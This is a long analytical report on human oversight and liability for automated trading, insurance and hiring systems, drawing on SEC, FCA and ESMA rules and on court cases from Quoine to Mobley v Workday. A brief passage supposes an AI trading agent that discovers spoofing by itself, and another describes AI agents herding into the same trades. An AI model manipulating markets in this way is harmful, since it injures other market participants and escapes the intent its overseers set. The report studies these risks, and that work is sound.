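### Latour and its parent's code

Latour had its own checks, but another company could change the software that handled orders after those checks. US rules generally protect the best price displayed on any exchange. A broker may mark an order to tell an exchange that it has also sent the orders needed to trade at any better prices elsewhere. The exchange can then execute the marked order immediately without checking for those prices, so it relies on the broker to mark orders accurately.

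Latour's orders passed through software it shared with its parent company, Tower Research. In June 2011 another trading team asked a Tower developer to change the shared code, and the developer removed some lines that seemed inefficient. Those lines carried the destination of certain Latour orders. After the change took effect in July, orders meant for three smaller exchanges no longer reached them, so the markings on many of Latour's other orders were false. This led Latour to send about 9.3 million improper orders over 15 months. Faults in its own code brought the total to about 12.6 million by August 2014.

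Latour had tried to guard against such changes. Only engineers it had approved could update its software, and they were supposed to tell Latour about any change that might affect it. But the engineers decided which changes might do so, and the developer did not know enough about Latour's message format to recognise the danger. Latour's post-trade checks missed the fault because they examined the orders as Latour had written them, before the shared software altered them. Latour found the problem only when an industry regulator asked about its trades, and then fixed it within hours.

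The SEC found that Latour did not have the "direct and exclusive control" of its risk checks that US rules require. The steps it had taken depended too heavily on its parent company's judgement. A firm that deploys an AI system is in a similar position if the supplier can update the model without telling the firm. Even if the firm tested the earlier version thoroughly, it may not know what it is now running.

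### What the US and EU rules require

Knight and Latour broke the US *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The EU's equivalent is a technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since 2018. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Under both the US rule and RTS 6, people make most of their decisions before or after trading.

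| | US market access rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | Controls must prevent erroneous orders and orders above credit or capital limits | Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages |
| Approval by a person | The chief executive certifies the controls each year | Someone chosen by senior management authorises each new or substantially changed system |
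| Stopping | Procedures must manage the risks; the SEC faulted Knight for giving staff no guidance on disconnecting | Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once |
| Software from others | The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of its risk checks | The firm remains fully responsible for what it buys or outsources |
| Review | At least once a year | A self-assessment every year |

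The US rule also applies when a broker lets customers trade through its connection. In a separate opinion, the SEC said the broker cannot rely on customers' assurances alone that they have suitable controls.

RTS 6 still requires approval for some individual orders. When a pre-trade check blocks an order, the firm may override the block only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This approval applies to a few unusual orders and involves someone other than the trader. Citigroup's pop-up, by contrast, left the person who had made the mistake to judge hundreds of warnings at once.

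RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's system produced its 284 alerts about large orders in six seconds, but nobody acted on them. Requiring fast alerts does little if a firm's staff do not know which ones matter.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and many applied them at a point that no order could bypass. The weaknesses were mainly in the people and procedures around the checks. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had little technical understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms.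 In a later reply to an information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA said it had required two of the firms to give formal assurances about their progress.

In February, the EU markets regulator ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade checks, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI. Deloitte traces the briefing to a review of firms' pre-trade checks that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but the law firm Macfarlanes reports that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their trading algorithms in their yearly self-assessments.

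Under the briefing, trading still counts as algorithmic even when a person intervenes, if a computer has determined any individual parameter of the order for purposes other than routing it or processing it afterwards (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by adding a person to approve orders.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has questioned whether human approval will remain practical. In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that AI capabilities seemed to be improving faster than they had six months earlier. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, she expected AI agents to devise trading strategies as well as carry them out. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents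 do is "unlikely to be realistic".

Firms have raised the same doubt. In a summary of discussions with them, the Bank of England (2026) noted that agentic AI challenged the whole concept of a human in the loop. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members of its advisory group on AI thought that this safeguard would come under strain as firms moved agents from back-office work into markets. The June minutes (2026) still list a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI more transparent. These views are compatible because a person can check a sample of an AI system's written work at leisure, but not a stream of orders that has already reached the market.

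Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability is more important. Accountability gives managers a reason to set good limits, but it does not stop an order. The Bank is also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Someone or something would still have to trigger the switch. Knight's staff could have disconnected their router, but they spent 45 minutes looking for the fault instead.

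Some risks cannot be controlled by any one firm's limits. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is testing for "herding", in which many AI agents make similar trades. In November its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Suppose 50 firms each limit their agents to selling $100 million of shares in an hour. If all the agents react to the same news, they could sell $5 billion in that hour without any firm exceeding its limit. Only an exchange or a public authority could control the total.

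### Whose state of mind counts

Courts often have to decide what a person knew or intended at the time of a trade. When an algorithm trades, there may be nobody thinking about the trade. In two decisions, courts looked instead at the people who had shaped the program's behaviour beforehand.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off its trading program from outside prices, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The exchange's software then forced some customers who had traded with borrowed money to close their positions. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its algorithm to quote a fallback price when there were too few orders. The algorithm sold the cryptocurrency ether at that price, about ten bitcoin each, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades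 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew of it. B2C2's program could not know anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority considered what the programmer knew from when the program was written until the contract was made. It asked whether the programmer had foreseen that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit this. The evidence did not show that, so B2C2 won. The majority's reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input.

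One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. The majority's approach lets a firm rely on instructions it gave in advance and in good faith, even when they produce a result nobody would have agreed to on the day. Mance would expect the firm to reconsider once it sees the result.

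In *United States v Coscia*, the evidence of intent was in the program's design. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, had commissioned software that placed small orders he wanted filled on one side of the market and large orders on the other to move the price, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. US law calls this *spoofing*, bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. Coscia did not decide to cancel each order himself, but a jury convicted him in 2015 and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

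The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The software cancelled them after a set time, or as soon as any of them began to fill. On one exchange, 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of the large ones. The court could therefore infer Coscia's intent for thousands of orders from what he had asked the software to do.

The programmer in Coscia's case was a witness, not a defendant, while the programmer in the Singapore case was a founder of B2C2 and so could speak for the firm. The cases suggest looking for the person who chose the behaviour, whether or not they wrote the code. That person is harder to identify if an AI system learns its own strategy. If a firm told an agent only to make money and it discovered spoofing on its own, there might be no design document or instruction showing an intent to cancel orders.

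### Full control or a bound on loss

Coscia's conviction supports the view that a person can fully control a system in advance. His software traded in the pattern he wanted thousands of times without his approving any single order, and it would have traded differently if he had wanted a different pattern. This fits Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view that a person can control a system through general plans made long before it acts. Approving each order would not have given him more control, and it would have made the scheme too slow to work.

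Controls set in advance also have strengths that approval lacks. People can choose a limit calmly, test it and ask colleagues to criticise it. At Citigroup, the hard blocks worked on a bank holiday when the trader and two monitoring teams failed.

A limit on order size prevents only the largest mistakes. A $4 billion cap on baskets would have prevented Citigroup's accident, but that is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken basket of $3 billion would have passed. The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was itself well below the cap. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also block more of the large orders that clients wanted.

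People also cannot set limits for dangers they have not thought of. Knight's managers had not considered that the router might malfunction, and B2C2's fallback price was a sensible precaution that led to absurd trades. Limits also go out of date, as Citigroup's price control did when the market calmed and nobody restored the old threshold.

Each side is right about a different kind of instruction. Coscia specified what his program should do, and it did so predictably, whereas Citigroup only set limits on what its systems could do. Instructions like Coscia's can give full control if the program is predictable and someone keeps checking the results. Limits like Citigroup's only bound the loss, however carefully the firm sets them. As firms replace fixed rules with AI agents that devise their own strategies, they will be able to specify less of the behaviour in advance and will rely more on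 limits for control.

The invented insurer could use the same method, for example by pausing its system whenever it recommended denying more than 400 of 1,000 claims. That would catch an update that doubled the usual 300 denials, but it would not identify the 60 wrong denials among the usual 300. The insurer would also have less reason than a trading firm to set a strict limit. Knight and Citigroup lost their own money when their controls failed, but an insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals.

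## When the law treats a human approval as a decision

A patient who challenges an insurer's denial of care may argue that the doctor who signed it never decided anything. This kind of argument carries weight in at least four areas of law. Under data protection law, the patient could claim that software made the decision alone. Employment law has a doctrine for managers who act on someone else's biased report, and public law has rules against officials who let others decide for them. Several US states have passed statutes on what a clinician must do before an insurer can refuse care.

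### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which firms can use in such decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. An insurer in the EU would therefore much prefer a court to find that its doctor made the decision.

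A signature alone does not guarantee that the law will treat an approval as a human decision. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". A doctor who signs denials without reading them is in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, but the law may still treat the denials as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

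The court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In a later case, C-203/22, the court held that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a firm claiming trade secrecy must put its claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

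The SCHUFA result rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the invented insurer's doctor signs 297 of 300 recommended denials, the recommendation leads to a denial 99 per cent of the time and is probably a decision in its own right. The *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how the data is used, would be answerable for it. That could be the supplier if it produces the scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA did, or the insurer if the supplier only follows instructions.

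If the doctor reverses 60 denials, the figure falls to 80 per cent, and the court gave no threshold for such cases. The figure would also be the same for a careful doctor with a faultless system as for a doctor who never opens a file. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of how the doctor reached each decision.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Judges in Amsterdam examined that kind of evidence in a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber's software had flagged them for suspected fraud, and Uber closed their accounts. The company said two members of its risk team made the final decision after looking at the software's findings and other facts. WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, reports that the first court accepted this as human intervention because the two employees had to agree.

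The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more demanding. In April 2023 it found that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the drivers, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had not explained how its reviewers influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that it had let these drivers give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków review team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The AI Incident Database notes that the reviewers' qualifications were also unclear.

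The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. One interview is fairly weak evidence, since an interviewer can also follow the procedure without really considering the case. But Uber had to prove that people had really been involved, and it had even less evidence of this for the other drivers.

The invented insurer would be in a similar position. Its doctor might read every file carefully and still look like a rubber stamp if the only record was a list of signatures. Notes of which clause the doctor checked, or of a call to the patient's own physician, would help a great deal, as would examples of recommendations the doctor had refused.

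On the same day, the court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers had asked for information that included the "fraud probability score" Ola gave them. The court treated calculating such scores as automated decision-making, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling.

Uber now faces a much larger penalty over decisions that the Dutch data protection authority says involved no reviewers. The authority fined it €824.99 million for automatically suspending drivers suspected of fraud, suspending or permanently removing drivers with low ratings, and failing to tell drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026 by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities.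 Uber has appealed. It said that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

If the fine stands, having a person at the final step will not protect a firm whose software has already done serious harm. Suppose the invented insurer's system froze payments for a patient's current treatment until a doctor could review the case. The freeze itself might count as an automated decision, even if the doctor later reviewed the case properly.

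### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and Britain

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a firm may struggle to claim that automation is necessary for a contract if a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer defeat the claim. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to the drivers' case. The study concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

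The proposal would therefore reduce the consequences for a firm that fails the test of meaningful review, without changing the test itself. It may not become law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October, but the European Parliament was still discussing the package in November. Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

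Britain has replaced its earlier rule on solely automated decisions with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which defines them as decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, firms have been free to make significant decisions that are solely automated if they provide safeguards, though stricter rules still apply to sensitive information such as health data. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO, the British regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An ICO impact assessment (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

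The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deploying firm should presume the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. This is practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law, but it would spare the firm from having to prove years later that its approvers had been paying attention.

### A biased report behind an independent decision

US employment law has dealt with approvers who were honest and had real authority but relied on someone else's biased account. Lawyers call this *cat's paw* liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them after the cat burns its paw.

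The leading case is *Staub v Proctor Hospital*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor and her boss both resented the time he spent on military duty. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. Her boss later reported that he had broken the terms of the warning, which Staub denied. The hospital's head of human resources, Linda Buck, reviewed his personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that the supervisor had fabricated the warning out of hostility to his military service, Buck did not ask the supervisor about it.

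An appeals court had ruled for the hospital because there was no evidence that Buck was hostile to reservists, and she had looked into the matter herself rather than relying entirely on the two supervisors. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee punished, and is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the punishment. Buck's judgement was also a cause, but a punishment can have more than one cause.

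Under *Staub*, an independent investigation does not automatically protect the employer. A biased report can remain a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the punishment was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation. Buck had read a file containing the disputed warning, but she could not have learned from it whether the warning was true. Two justices would have protected an employer whose decision-maker had made a reasonable investigation.

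In an earlier case, *EEOC v BCI Coca-Cola*, a human resources official fired a Black employee without having met him or knowing his race. She relied on his file and a supervisor's account, and there was evidence that the supervisor treated Black employees worse. A federal appeals court let the case continue in 2006. It said that simply asking an employee for their version of events may be enough to defeat the inference of discrimination, much as an interview helped Uber with the fourth driver. After *Staub*, asking may not be enough if the employer then does nothing to check the answer.

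The doctrine does not apply directly to insurance claims, and an AI system has no hostility or intention. To apply the same reasoning to the invented insurer, a patient would have to find a person behind the recommendation. Suppose an official adjusted the system to flag more claims from disabled patients because they were expensive. The doctor's good faith would not break the causal link between that adjustment and the denial. Reading a summary produced by the same system would not break it either, because the summary could repeat the bias, as Staub's file did. The doctor would have to establish from the policy and the original medical record that the denial was right regardless of the system's recommendation.

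If the 60 wrong denials were unintentional software errors, reasoning based on *Staub* would not help those patients, however careless the doctor had been.

### Deciding under dictation or by rigid rule

Public law usually binds public bodies and not private insurers, so suppose the invented insurer's doctor worked instead for a public health scheme in England or Australia. When a law gives a particular official the power to decide, that official must not act *under dictation*, which means letting someone else decide. Officials also must not *fetter* their discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that they ignore the individual case. An Australian statute of 1977 on judicial review lists both as improper uses of power.

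The English case of *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) shows how an official can hand over a decision without being ordered to. A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to grant permission, but his policy was to refuse if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister refused. A judge quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide.

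A doctor who signs whenever the system recommends denial follows a similar policy. It is harder to say who is dictating, because software is not an official or even a person. The dictation argument works better against a manager who tells doctors never to override the system. Without such an instruction, fettering is the better argument, because a fixed threshold for denials is a kind of policy.

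But public bodies may use strict policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a government department refused grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. A department that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided the department will listen to anyone with something new to say.

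This rule allows more automation than it first appears to. The scheme could deny every test missing from a list if a doctor was willing and able to make exceptions for patients who gave good reasons. The doctor would not have to reopen every routine case. But patients need to know the policy exists in order to argue against it, and a doctor who has two seconds per file cannot consider their arguments.

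### Pintarich and the missing mental process

An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether there can be a decision if nobody has thought about it. In 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich and agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed interest. An officer had entered information into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and had not checked the wording before it went out.

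In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges held that the letter did not record any decision to cancel the rest of the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so Pintarich could not rely on it.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how officials make decisions. He also thought it would undermine sound administration if an agency could send a letter that looked like a decision and later disown it because of what had or had not gone on in an officer's mind.

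Kerr's view seems better for cases like this one. The taxpayer could not find out what the officer was thinking, whereas the tax office controlled the template and could have checked it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating an approved computer program's decision as that of the responsible minister or official.

The majority's test is also hard to apply to a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds. The doctor intends to sign and knows the letters will be denials, so there is some mental process. But the doctor has reached no conclusion about any particular patient. A court could treat this as a single decision to approve the batch, as 50 badly made decisions, or perhaps as no decision on any individual claim. *Pintarich* does not settle this, because the tax officer in that case did not mean to grant what the letter appeared to grant.

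### Statutes that require a clinician to decide

State legislatures in the US have begun to define what the doctor must do. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make the determination, and must do so by reviewing and considering:

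- the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care
- the patient's medical history, as applicable
- the patient's individual clinical circumstances.

Insurers must also ensure that the software uses the patient's clinical information and does not rely solely on data about groups. California already required a qualified clinician to make denials on medical grounds, so the limits on software are most of what is new. Other states word their laws differently, and the differences matter for a doctor who agrees with a recommendation.

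| State | Rule for denials on medical grounds | Doctor who signs unread | Doctor who reads the record and agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A clinician must review and consider the patient's information | Breach | Lawful |
| Nebraska, since January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis | Probably a breach | Lawful |
| Arizona, since July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone's recommendation | Breach | Lawful |
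| Texas, since September 2025 | An automated system may not make the determination "wholly or partly" | Breach | Probably lawful, but open to argument |

The Texas wording is the strictest on its face. If a recommendation influenced the doctor, a patient could argue that the system had partly made the determination. A court might answer that advising a doctor is different from deciding, but that answer would depend largely on whether the doctor had exercised judgement. Arizona's wording better fits the case of the Cigna doctors who handled requests that nurses had marked for denial, because it covers reliance on recommendations from people as well as software.

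None of the four sets a minimum time per case. At Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds, a doctor could not have considered a patient's history. If the average were four minutes, an insurer could at least argue that its doctors had done so, and a regulator would have to look at how complex the cases were and what the doctors had opened on screen.

The statutes also have gaps. They apply to judgements about medical necessity, so an insurer might avoid them by refusing a treatment on the contractual ground that the policy excludes it. They might not cover the invented insurer's 60 wrong denials if the system had misread what the policies covered. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

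Patients may also have a contract claim. In *Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer used an algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients after they left hospital. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach of contract claim proceed because the plan documents had described clinical staff and physicians as making these decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions, and the ruling did not establish that it had.

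### What an insurer would have to prove

Similar evidence matters under these doctrines, though few of them list it. To make the decision, a doctor needs enough time to consider the case, some information from a source other than the recommender, and authority to depart from the recommendation. It is easier to believe that the doctor had all three if the doctor has sometimes departed from recommendations. Turki's account of the Uber case focuses on information and authority, because the company had not shown that its reviewers had them.

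An approval should not have to come from someone who has overridden the AI before to count as a decision, since a low override rate does not prove that a doctor is careless. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them would provide better evidence, but courts have mostly had to rely on records of what reviewers did.

The doctrines differ on how much influence a recommendation may have. Buck had full authority to fire Staub and had looked at a file before she did. That might well have counted as meaningful human involvement under Article 22, but it did not protect the hospital in *Staub*, because her decision still depended on a report she had not verified. A doctor can therefore make a real decision under data protection law and still pass on someone else's bias.

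They differ even more on what follows if the doctor did not decide. Under Article 22, the organisation behind the software has still made a decision, and the patient can demand an explanation and contest it. Under California's statute, the insurer has denied care unlawfully. Under the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, there may be no decision. That could help a patient who was denied care, because the claim would still be undecided, but it could hurt a patient whose approval letter came from the same unread batch and who has already had the operation.

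## How the law divides liability among supplier, firm and approver

After finding a denial wrongful, a court must still decide who pays for the harm. Many legal rules make this depend on control, which can mean control over a worker, a company, an operation or a set of personal data. Other rules make a party pay regardless of who controlled the decision.

### Four legal meanings of control

Suppose that a holding company owns the invented insurer, and that a manager at the insurer sets the threshold for recommending a denial.

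One legal meaning of control is the right to direct another person's work. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause on the job. In US law, an employee is someone whose employer has the right to control the "manner and means" of their work. The Supreme Court adopted a version of this test in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v Darden* (1992), a dispute over an insurance agent's pension. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right counts even if the employer seldom uses it. The insurer could therefore be liable for its doctor's negligence even if no manager ever told the doctor how to read a file.

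Section 20(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes anyone who controls a person or company that breaks the Act liable too, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. US courts disagree about what else an investor who sues must prove. In *Howard v Everex Systems* (2000), a federal appeals court in California held that the investor need not show that the controlling person used this power or took part in the fraud, but the federal appeals court in New York requires some culpable participation.

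In *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court instead looked for the party that directed the harmful operation. A chemical company had polluted a site in Michigan, and the government wanted its parent company to pay for the clean-up as an "operator" of the plant. The court held that an operator must manage, direct or conduct operations specifically related to pollution. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* explains that the test is whether the parent ran the plant, not whether it ran the subsidiary. Owning the subsidiary and choosing its board were not enough. But one of the parent's own managers had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs, so the court sent the case back to have his role examined more closely.

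A federal appeals court applied the test again in *PPG Industries v United States* (2020). Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) explains that the US government had regulated chromium production and controlled its distribution during the Second World War. The court held that the government was not an operator of the chromium plant because it had not run the plant's waste disposal. A party can therefore greatly influence how much a business produces without being liable for the harm the business causes.

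Under EU data protection law, a controller is a party that determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of using personal data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice considered a German training company with a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it had helped set the criteria for those statistics. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

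| What the party must control | Rule | Party it could name in the insurer example |
|---|---|---|
| The manner and means of someone's work | Employer liability | The insurer, for the doctor's negligence |
| A company's management and policies | Section 20(a) | The holding company, if the insurer misled investors about its denials |
| The operation that does the harm | *Bestfoods*, applied by analogy | The insurer, and the holding company only if its own staff help to set the threshold |
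| The purposes and means of using personal data | EU data protection law | The insurer, and the supplier if it uses patients' data for its own purposes |

The doctor appears in the table only as someone whose work the insurer controls. The doctor may still be liable for negligence, depending on how carefully they acted.

### Mobley v Workday and the supplier as agent

The supplier is harder to classify. It is not the insurer's employee, but it might be its *agent*, someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. A US lawsuit about hiring software is testing this idea.

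Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The main US laws against job discrimination apply to "any agent" of an employer as well as to the employer. In July 2024 a federal district court in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but let him argue that its software had a discriminatory effect.

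Lin's reasoning relied on employers having allegedly delegated candidate screening to Workday. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not become an employer's agent if the employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40.

The theory is awkward because an agent must be subject to the employer's control, yet the complaint is that employers let Workday's software make decisions for them, by rules they could not inspect. Chang replies that employers keep the *right* to control Workday's work. They can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. But customers can usually stop using a spreadsheet too, so these rights do little to distinguish an agent from a toolmaker. The main difference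 is that the employer has delegated a decision to the agent.

Some of Workday's products only make recommendations for recruiters to review. Chang argues that the supplier is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. On this view, a supplier could be an agent of one customer but not of another that uses the same product. Chang's test has the usual weakness of override rates, which is that a careful recruiter would also rarely override very good software.

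The case has grown since 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday called the claims false and said its tools do not make hiring decisions.

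California's rules on agents are clearer than the federal ones. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, from 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that each employer chooses which features to use and that its recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison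 is sound, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

### Paying without having controlled the decision

Under *strict liability*, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The leading US case on products is *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user on the head. The Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by defects in products they sell knowing that buyers will not inspect them. The manufacturer had to pay even though the user was controlling the tool when the accident happened. This reasoning is almost the opposite of the argument for human approval, which relies on the user to find the defects.

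A *non-delegable duty* has a similar effect on the deploying firm. A firm with such a duty remains liable if a contractor performs it carelessly, even if the firm chose the contractor well. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council responsible for the school would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. The court said such duties are owed mainly to vulnerable people in an organisation's care who have no control over how it performs them.

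US courts have applied the idea to insurers. In *Natividad v Alexsis* (1994), the Supreme Court of Texas held that an insurer could not delegate its duty to handle an injured worker's claim fairly, and that the outside firm handling the claim owed the worker no such duty. The court has since abolished that duty for injured workers' claims, but the reasoning shows how a rule can place all liability on the deploying firm. If a similar duty applied to the invented insurer, it could not escape liability by proving that the supplier controlled the software.

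Non-delegable duties fit AI systems imperfectly. In *Woodland*, the council was liable only if a contractor had been careless. If software replaces the contractor, a patient may have to show that somebody built, tested or used it carelessly, because software cannot itself be negligent.

### The manufacturer's control in EU product law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability with a test of control. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still cover older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

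A traditional manufacturer loses control of a toaster when it leaves the factory, but an AI supplier can change its product years later. Under the directive, a product is within the *manufacturer's control* in either of two situations:

- The manufacturer integrates a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or allows someone else to do so.
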